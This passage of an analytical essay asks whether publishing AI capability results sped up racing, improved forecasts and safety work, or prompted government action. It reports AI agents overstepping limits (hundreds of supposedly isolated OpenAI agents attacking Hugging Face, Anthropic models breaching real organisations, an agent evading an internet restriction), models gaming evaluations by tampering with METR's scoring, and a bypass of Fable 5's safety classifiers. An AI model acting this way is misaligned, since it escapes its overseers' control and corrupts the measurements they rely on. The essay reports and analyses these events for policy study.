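On 27 January, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips. Sam Altman called R1 impressive and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases, which is evidence that he wanted to go faster. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but this shows no acceleration, because OpenAI had announced in December that the model would arrive around the end of January.

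Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of mid-2026 for it. If that is even roughly true, markets moved because of what R1 implied about costs and competition, not because customers were leaving American companies. Investors had far more to go on than a test score, though, since the release included a working method and a model that anyone could download. The large American companies did not cut their spending on data centres in the year R1 was released.

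### Mythos Preview: scores without a release

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest there is to a case of capability news without a release. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a long account of what the model could do but let only selected organisations use it. The model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks that Anthropic reported, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, it scored 77.8 against 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The gap was much smaller on mathematics olympiad problems, at 97.6 to 95.2. OpenAI could see from these scores that it was behind and on which tasks.

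Google, which develops the competing Gemini models, was among the organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. People were already discussing the model before Anthropic announced it. By the end of March, Geeky Gadgets' *Why Anthropic is Delaying the Public Release of Claude Mythos* had compared it with an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Spud, though that article was largely speculation.

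OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced a model. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of OpenAI's flagship, fine-tuned (given extra training) for defensive security work and offered at first to a limited group. A week is long enough to bring forward a launch, and perhaps to do some fine-tuning, but not to build a frontier model. OpenAI gave a different reason for the timing. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes the company as saying that it was preparing for more capable models of its own over the next few months. Willison also notes that OpenAI launched its programme for giving verified users easier access to cybersecurity tools in February, before Anthropic's announcement.

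*OpenAI imita a Anthropic en todo, menos en lo único que importa* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, treats the release as plain imitation and points out that OpenAI copied the restricted access and the reasoning behind it as well as the product. On that reading, news of a dangerous capability can spread caution as well as haste, since OpenAI could have offered its model to everyone and taken Anthropic's customers. But the same article describes months of copying that had nothing to do with Mythos Preview, including coding tools, control of a user's desktop and a $100 subscription. OpenAI was racing before Anthropic published the scores, and an OpenAI memo from March had already said that Anthropic's success should be an alarm signal.

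OpenAI wanted the same customers. Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting to brief members of Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so that they could sign up for its cyber model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger general model, followed on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It was the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and became the first model to complete another simulation.

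OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. Meta's team spent 78 days on OPT-175B, including 33 days of training, even though it was copying a known model and most of the method was already public. OpenAI had shut down its video generator Sora on 24 March, according to R&D World, and said it needed the chips for work that included Spud, a model in development. If Spud became GPT-5.5, as the dates suggest, its development was well advanced before the announcement. The announcement might have moved the release forward by days or weeks, or persuaded OpenAI to spend less time on testing, but nobody has published evidence of either.

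Altman publicly accused Anthropic of marketing based on fear, and compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. His remarks are poor evidence of what he believed, because an executive has obvious reasons to belittle a competitor. But outsiders can easily doubt scores for a model they can't use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, complained that Anthropic had not reported how often the model raised false alarms or compared it with conventional tools for finding flaws.

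After the news about Mythos, as with ChatGPT, investors turned first to the developer that had made the news. Within eight days, some were offering to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double its previous one, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the end of the month, Infobae reported, trades in some private markets valued the company at over $1 trillion. Anthropic had also announced at the beginning of April that its annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, apparently more than OpenAI's, so investors could have been responding to its revenue rather than to the model's capabilities.

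Later launches are even harder to use as evidence. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) presented OpenAI's new model as a challenge to Mythos 5 on 26 June, seventeen days after Anthropic launched it. But journalists naturally describe a launch as a reply to the last one, and launches are so frequent that almost any new model comes soon after a rival's.

### How long does a lead last?

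The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index and records which model ranks first. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by o1, lasted 98 days.

These figures make the race between companies look closer than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, by about half a point, although the uncertainty range for each score was roughly ten points wide. An unreleased model can't take first place, so the index misses the kind of lead that Kokotajlo worries about.

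Epoch AI has also measured how far models with downloadable weights lag behind the best models of any kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the model it is catching up with. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

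How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The newsletter Interconnects notes that the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1, but warns that such tests use simple set-ups and leave out the coding tools that models train with. Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

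Short leads could arise whether or not rivals copy each other. With copying, a new result shows competitors what is possible, and they match it a few months later. But leads would be just as short if four developers with similar chips and ideas improved independently at the same rate. If each released a new model every 28 weeks and the releases were evenly spaced, first place would change hands every seven weeks, even if none of them had heard of the others. Similarly, open models would stay four months behind if their developers had less computing power and so reached each level four months later.

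GPT-4's long lead is a little more informative. OpenAI published the model's scores and sold access to it but kept most of the method secret, and rivals took almost a year to overtake it. So knowing that such a model was possible did not let them catch up quickly. Later leads were much shorter, even though the largest developers had become more secretive about their methods. If rivals had caught up mainly through hints about method, greater secrecy should have lengthened the leads. More money, more chips and more frequent releases would explain the change better, although the money and chips came partly from the excitement over ChatGPT and GPT-4.

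### What would settle the question

A sceptic can explain most of these cases without reference to published scores. DeepMind was scaling up language models before GPT-3, Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT, DeepSeek was using reinforcement learning before o1, and OpenAI was working on Spud before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came in the same month. AISI sees such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that kept improving its general models would have arrived at them.

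Capability news also spreads without publication when researchers change employers. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, seven months before the GPT-3 paper, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI. Researchers can spread the news this way without revealing any secrets, since someone who has seen an approach work will be more willing to pursue it elsewhere. News of unreleased products also leaks. In November 2026, a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), described how people had spotted an unreleased OpenAI model in a customer's billing records and an unreleased Anthropic model in Anthropic's own source code. A developer that published nothing might keep its progress from the public but not from its competitors.

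Still, leaks and rumours rarely include full benchmark scores, and an executive may need firmer evidence to justify moving hundreds of people to a new project. Irving's "organizational push" is an example of such evidence prompting a company to act when its researchers were already interested. The sceptical reading is strongest for recent models, whose developers all pursue similar goals with similar methods. It is weaker for GPT-3, which showed the large commercial value of an approach that many researchers had doubted. Another such surprise could have a similar effect, even if a gain of a few points on a familiar benchmark would not.

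To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to compare capabilities that a leading developer announced early with equally difficult ones that it kept secret for longer. Suppose a developer gains two such capabilities in January and announces one in February and the other in August. If rivals match the first in June and the second in December, publication probably sped them up. If they match both in June, publication probably made no difference. The comparison needs several such pairs, because developers may publish the very results they expect rivals to match soon anyway.

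Past delays offer a rough version of this test. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. If rivals started their projects soon after the papers appeared, rather than soon after the models existed, the papers probably influenced them. Nobody publicised another model like GPT-3 until a year after the paper, which is ample time for a project to start in response. But release dates don't show when a project started, and companies rarely disclose that.

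Much better evidence would come from internal records showing when a rival approved a project, how many chips it assigned, when it planned to release the model and how many weeks it set aside for safety tests. The records would also have to show whether the rival changed its plans because of the news or for another reason, such as the developers' own pauses in the summer of 2026. Some may become public through lawsuits, as OpenAI's early emails did. For Mythos Preview, the most useful document would be OpenAI's early-March schedule for testing and releasing GPT-5.5, from before the rumours, which could be compared with the schedule it followed.

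## Whether published results have improved forecasts and safety work

Bostrom hoped that information about AI capabilities would help people forecast AI risks, and that better forecasts would lead to more work on the control problem where it was most needed. But forecasters may misjudge the future even with every published test score, and people may not act on an accurate forecast.

### How METR measures a time horizon

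Many forecasters rely on a chart from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The chart plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon and its shorter 80% time horizon.

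The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person. The model also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

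METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours for a new employee than for somebody who wrote the code. METR (2026) notes that horizons are about as long in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve reading a computer screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

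### Did the chart predict anything?

Forecasters use the chart by extending its trend line. METR's first measurements, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months over the previous six years. Since 2024, it doubled faster, roughly every four months.

One can check both rates against what happened. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about three and a half hours on the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra thirteen months after GPT-5. By then, the horizon would have reached about 13 hours if it had doubled every seven months, and about 34 hours if it had doubled every four. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. The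 article also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A forecast based on the long-run trend would have been too low by a factor of three, while one that gave more weight to recent years would have been close. METR had changed its tasks again by November, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, this is a success for published information, because public scores were enough to make the better prediction.

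Forecasters who had the scores still disagreed about what would follow from them. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts, alongside forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

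Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute wrote in another 2026 publication that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts misinterpreted the published results, and publishing more might not have corrected their mistake.

### What happened inside Anthropic

Forecasters have done worse at predicting how much AI speeds up AI research. This matters for the control problem because people will have less time to solve it if AI systems help build their own successors. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each system designs a better one without human help.

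On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the acceleration could be due to the growing use of AI in research, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

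Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz argues that people could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion from the public record. Anyone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress at the usual rate before and after. The acceleration became clear once the graph included Anthropic's unreleased models.

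The report quickly changed forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster, so he now expected full automation of that research sooner. He became only moderately more confident that an explosive acceleration would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The AI Futures Project also revised its timelines. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, recounts that Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state.

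Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks forecasters should have believed them. Their doubt was understandable, because a company that says its product is improving astonishingly fast may just be advertising. METR's report was persuasive because METR had no product to sell and had investigated the question itself, so the source of a published result can matter as much to forecasters as its content.

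### Benchmarks and real work

Other evidence suggests that people who rely on the charts expect too much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's measurements with data from OpenAI and Google about how well AI does the companies' own work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart implied, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group.

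OpenAI's figures do show a large gap between how agents perform on tests and on real work. According to *Research acceleration*, agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours on OpenAI's real work, while the best models had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tests. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

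The same figures also show fast progress, since the success rates in March were 23% and 13%. Mowshowitz, using METR's findings at Anthropic, puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam, using OpenAI's task data, puts it well behind. Both can be right because they are measuring different things. An AI system could greatly speed up research by doing many short jobs quickly, even if it still can't reliably complete long ones.

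METR added more open-ended tasks to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

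The models failed at some jobs, including designing a good test for dangerous behaviour, which is part of safety research. A funder who sees only the coding scores might assume that AI will soon take over this research too, and plan control work on that basis.

### Where the measurements run out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By 2026 it was running short of them. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. By the end of February, METR was calling the set "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026). When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart of these task lengths in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

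Cheating makes the numbers even less certain. A model can get credit for a task without doing it, such as by tampering with the program that marks the answer, so METR's staff review suspicious runs by hand. METR's June estimates of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. If horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress.

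Ordinary measurement error does much less harm to forecasts. METR (2026) estimated in March that the best models' true 50% horizons could be about 30% lower than measured because of uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and it could not rule out a reduction of up to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction means a forecast is about two months too early, and a 60% reduction means it is about five months too early. The error matters more to someone who needs to know what a model can do today, such as a company deciding whether to leave it unsupervised overnight.

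Public measurements also leave out models in internal deployment. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and the measurement usually takes at least a week or two. METR isn't obliged to cover every model, and its page still lacked figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 months after OpenAI and Anthropic released them. Its published figures therefore tend to be furthest behind when companies are using their best systems only internally.

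METR's investigation at Anthropic partly filled this gap, but the public saw only some of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on hidden evidence. Readers therefore learned that METR foresaw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but they could not check its analysis.

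Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is some evidence for Bostrom's worry about racing, since a leading developer evidently believes that facts about its progress can help its rivals. But companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and the hidden evidence probably included details of how Anthropic does its research as well as how fast it is progressing.

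### Restraint after capability findings

If information about capabilities makes developers more careful, one would expect them to hold back after a worrying test result, before anything has gone wrong. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is one example. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

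On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Critical is the level above High in the framework OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

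The finding changed who could use which of Astra's abilities and how OpenAI handled the model internally. OpenAI still began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

It is also hard to credit the test results alone, because by August OpenAI already knew that its own agents had attacked another company, which gave it a fresh reason to take cyber abilities seriously. In both cases, the developer acted on its own tests before the public saw the results. These cases show that capability findings can make insiders more careful, but not that publishing them does. Publication may have helped indirectly, since a company that has publicly called its model dangerous would be embarrassed to release it without safeguards.

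Anthropic provided a counter-example in early 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported at the time. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the same day that Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, its most dangerous model up to then. One did not necessarily cause the other.

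The new condition also makes information about rivals more important, because Anthropic can't be sure it has a significant lead if competitors hide their best models.

### Pauses after accidents

The longest interruptions to training came after things went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had joined the attack. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

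Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it later said it did "at a real competitive cost".

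Safety staffing shows a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that the weeks of work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as it hired new researchers and existing ones changed jobs. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth started before the attack on Hugging Face but sped up significantly after OpenAI responded to the attack. Some of the increase might therefore have come from what OpenAI knew about its models' abilities, and a good deal probably came from that accident.

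The two causes are hard to separate completely, because an accident can also reveal a capability. Before July, few people would have known that hundreds of AI agents could organise an attack nobody had asked for. But an accident also proves that a company's controls failed, which a high test score does not. A manager can see a high score and still believe that the safeguards will hold, but that is much harder to believe after they have failed.

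If developers mainly respond to accidents, the foresight Bostrom hoped for has contributed little. Forecasts are meant to let people prepare before the first disaster, and some disasters may be impossible to recover from. Disclosing accidents still helps other developers check whether their own tests have the same fault, but that is openness about safety failures more than about capabilities.

The pauses were also temporary. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run after pausing it for a few weeks in August. In September it said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and Epoch AI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that it did. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before while its chief executive was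 calling for everyone to slow down.

### The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November

Employees of the leading laboratories called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is weak evidence that publication persuades people, because many employees can see unpublished results. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both made public statements on 30 November 2026, can see even more of them.

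Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that developers still need to slow down enough to get through the present period safely, because everything was happening faster and AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.

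Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January because it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

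This is the best example so far of a developer slowing down because of what its systems can do, without an accident of its own as the stated cause. METR's public report on Anthropic, which came out earlier that month, can't have caused the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a document it filed on 26 October, ten days before METR published. METR's investigation was already under way by then, though, and may have influenced the decision.

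Tech Trenches also doubts how much the delay means. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The blogger does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

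Amodei thinks such steps spread to other companies. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down why, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, publishing what a company does about its risks puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. He has an obvious interest in this account. He also concedes that a safety-minded company has more influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the field.

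### OpenAI's proposal for a shared measure

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability.

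They complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is close to the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms can slow down together only if each can see what the other is doing. As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its progress in perplexity, even though it considers the figures competitively sensitive.

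Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity also stays useful as models improve, whereas ordinary tests stop being useful once models reach the top score, as happened with METR's tasks.

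The measure has serious weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that developers kept to the limits or what would happen to any that didn't.

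The forecasters at the AI Futures Project wanted much more from both companies. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement.

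## How governments have responded to capability news

Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to show governments when and where to intervene, which might make nationalization more likely. By early December 2026, the US government had investigated AI companies, signed a voluntary accord with six of them and, on one occasion, caused a developer to withdraw its two most advanced models. It had not taken a share in any leading developer. The forms of control run roughly from weak to strong:

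| Form of control | What the government gains | US record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Information, and a threat of penalties | Under way |
| Voluntary accord | Public promises without legal force | Six companies signed on 29 September |
| Testing before release | An early look at models, and influence over launches | Voluntary, under an order of 2 June |
| Export order | A say over who may use a model | One, in force for 18 days in June |
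| Ownership stake | A share of profits, and perhaps votes | Talk only |
| Nationalization | Ownership or full control | Calls from outside government |

The ranking is rough, since a small stake without votes would give the government less say over a company than an export order does.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI is weak evidence for Bostrom's prediction. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, links the investigation to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Axios reported in September that the investigation also covered Anthropic and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Neither account connects the investigation to a published test result.

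### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. Both use the same underlying model. On Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked conversations and blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity work.

Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were unavoidable.

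On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban took effect immediately and applied both inside the United States and abroad, including to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warned customers that the ban could cover indirect use. For example, if a company had built Fable 5 into its sales software, a foreign employee might break the rules just by using that software.

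The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and CNN found that the "trusted partner" who discovered it was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

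Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, even its small, cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but the government has published no evidence against them. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong.

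Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The US government kept some influence over Anthropic after lifting its curbs on the Fable and Mythos models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, he also reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards,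 and to provide staff and computing power for government research.

This was expropriation in a limited sense. For 18 days the government decided who could use the results of Anthropic's work, without Anthropic's consent. It did not take the weights, the staff or the revenue.

### Was it the capability, the release or the bypass?

Anthropic had been telling the public since 7 April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but no known export order followed for nine weeks. Officials had also helped test Fable 5 before the launch and let the launch go ahead. So neither public nor private knowledge of the model's abilities was enough to produce the order.

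Amazon's report triggered the order, but it would have alarmed nobody if it had been about an ordinary model. Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, and the government left it alone. Officials apparently feared that the bypass gave the public access to Mythos-level abilities. But worry about the bypass alone doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which few people could use and which had fewer safeguards to get around.

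The release also mattered, because a flaw in a model's safeguards is not urgent if nobody can use the model. Most plausibly, officials believed the underlying model was dangerous, accepted its release because they trusted the safeguards, and panicked when a credible company told them the safeguards had failed. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials misread what Amazon had found.

Keeping the scores secret would probably not have saved Anthropic. The government had seen the model before the public did, and it learned of the bypass through a company that worked with it. Bostrom's argument depends on the government learning when to act, but in this case it learned this through private channels.

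Publicity may still have influenced how officials interpreted an ambiguous report, as the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus believed. Anthropic had called its model too dangerous for general release and then advertised the barriers around it. Girnus wrote that the company "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". Kahn (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, alongside others who found the order absurd.

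More capability information might also have prevented the order. A comparison showing that less capable models could do the same things eventually weakened the case against Fable 5. If officials had seen such a comparison on 11 June, they would have had less reason to act on the 12th. They can't make that comparison if only a model's most frightening results are published.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer case of a government seeking to limit a model's release because of its capabilities. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold gives the model's advanced capabilities as the reason and mentions no bypass. OpenAI objected to making such approval a long-term practice. The model was not yet on the market, so the government was probably acting on what OpenAI had told it privately. The case supports the idea that a government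 intervenes when it knows a powerful system is coming, but it doesn't show that publishing test scores makes intervention more likely.

Capability news probably also helped bring about voluntary testing. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had worked with officials on this approach for ten weeks. The work therefore began around 21 April, two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview. The timing suggests a link, though officials may already have been planning something similar.

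The order also worked against the aims that officials usually give for controlling AI. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that it would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home and make investors warier of American AI companies. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, pointed out that the government was willing to sell advanced AI chips to China while it banned the British from using Claude. He also suggested that some people who fear AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. Any slowdown would probably have been brief, because rivals could carry on.

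### The dispute with the Defense Department

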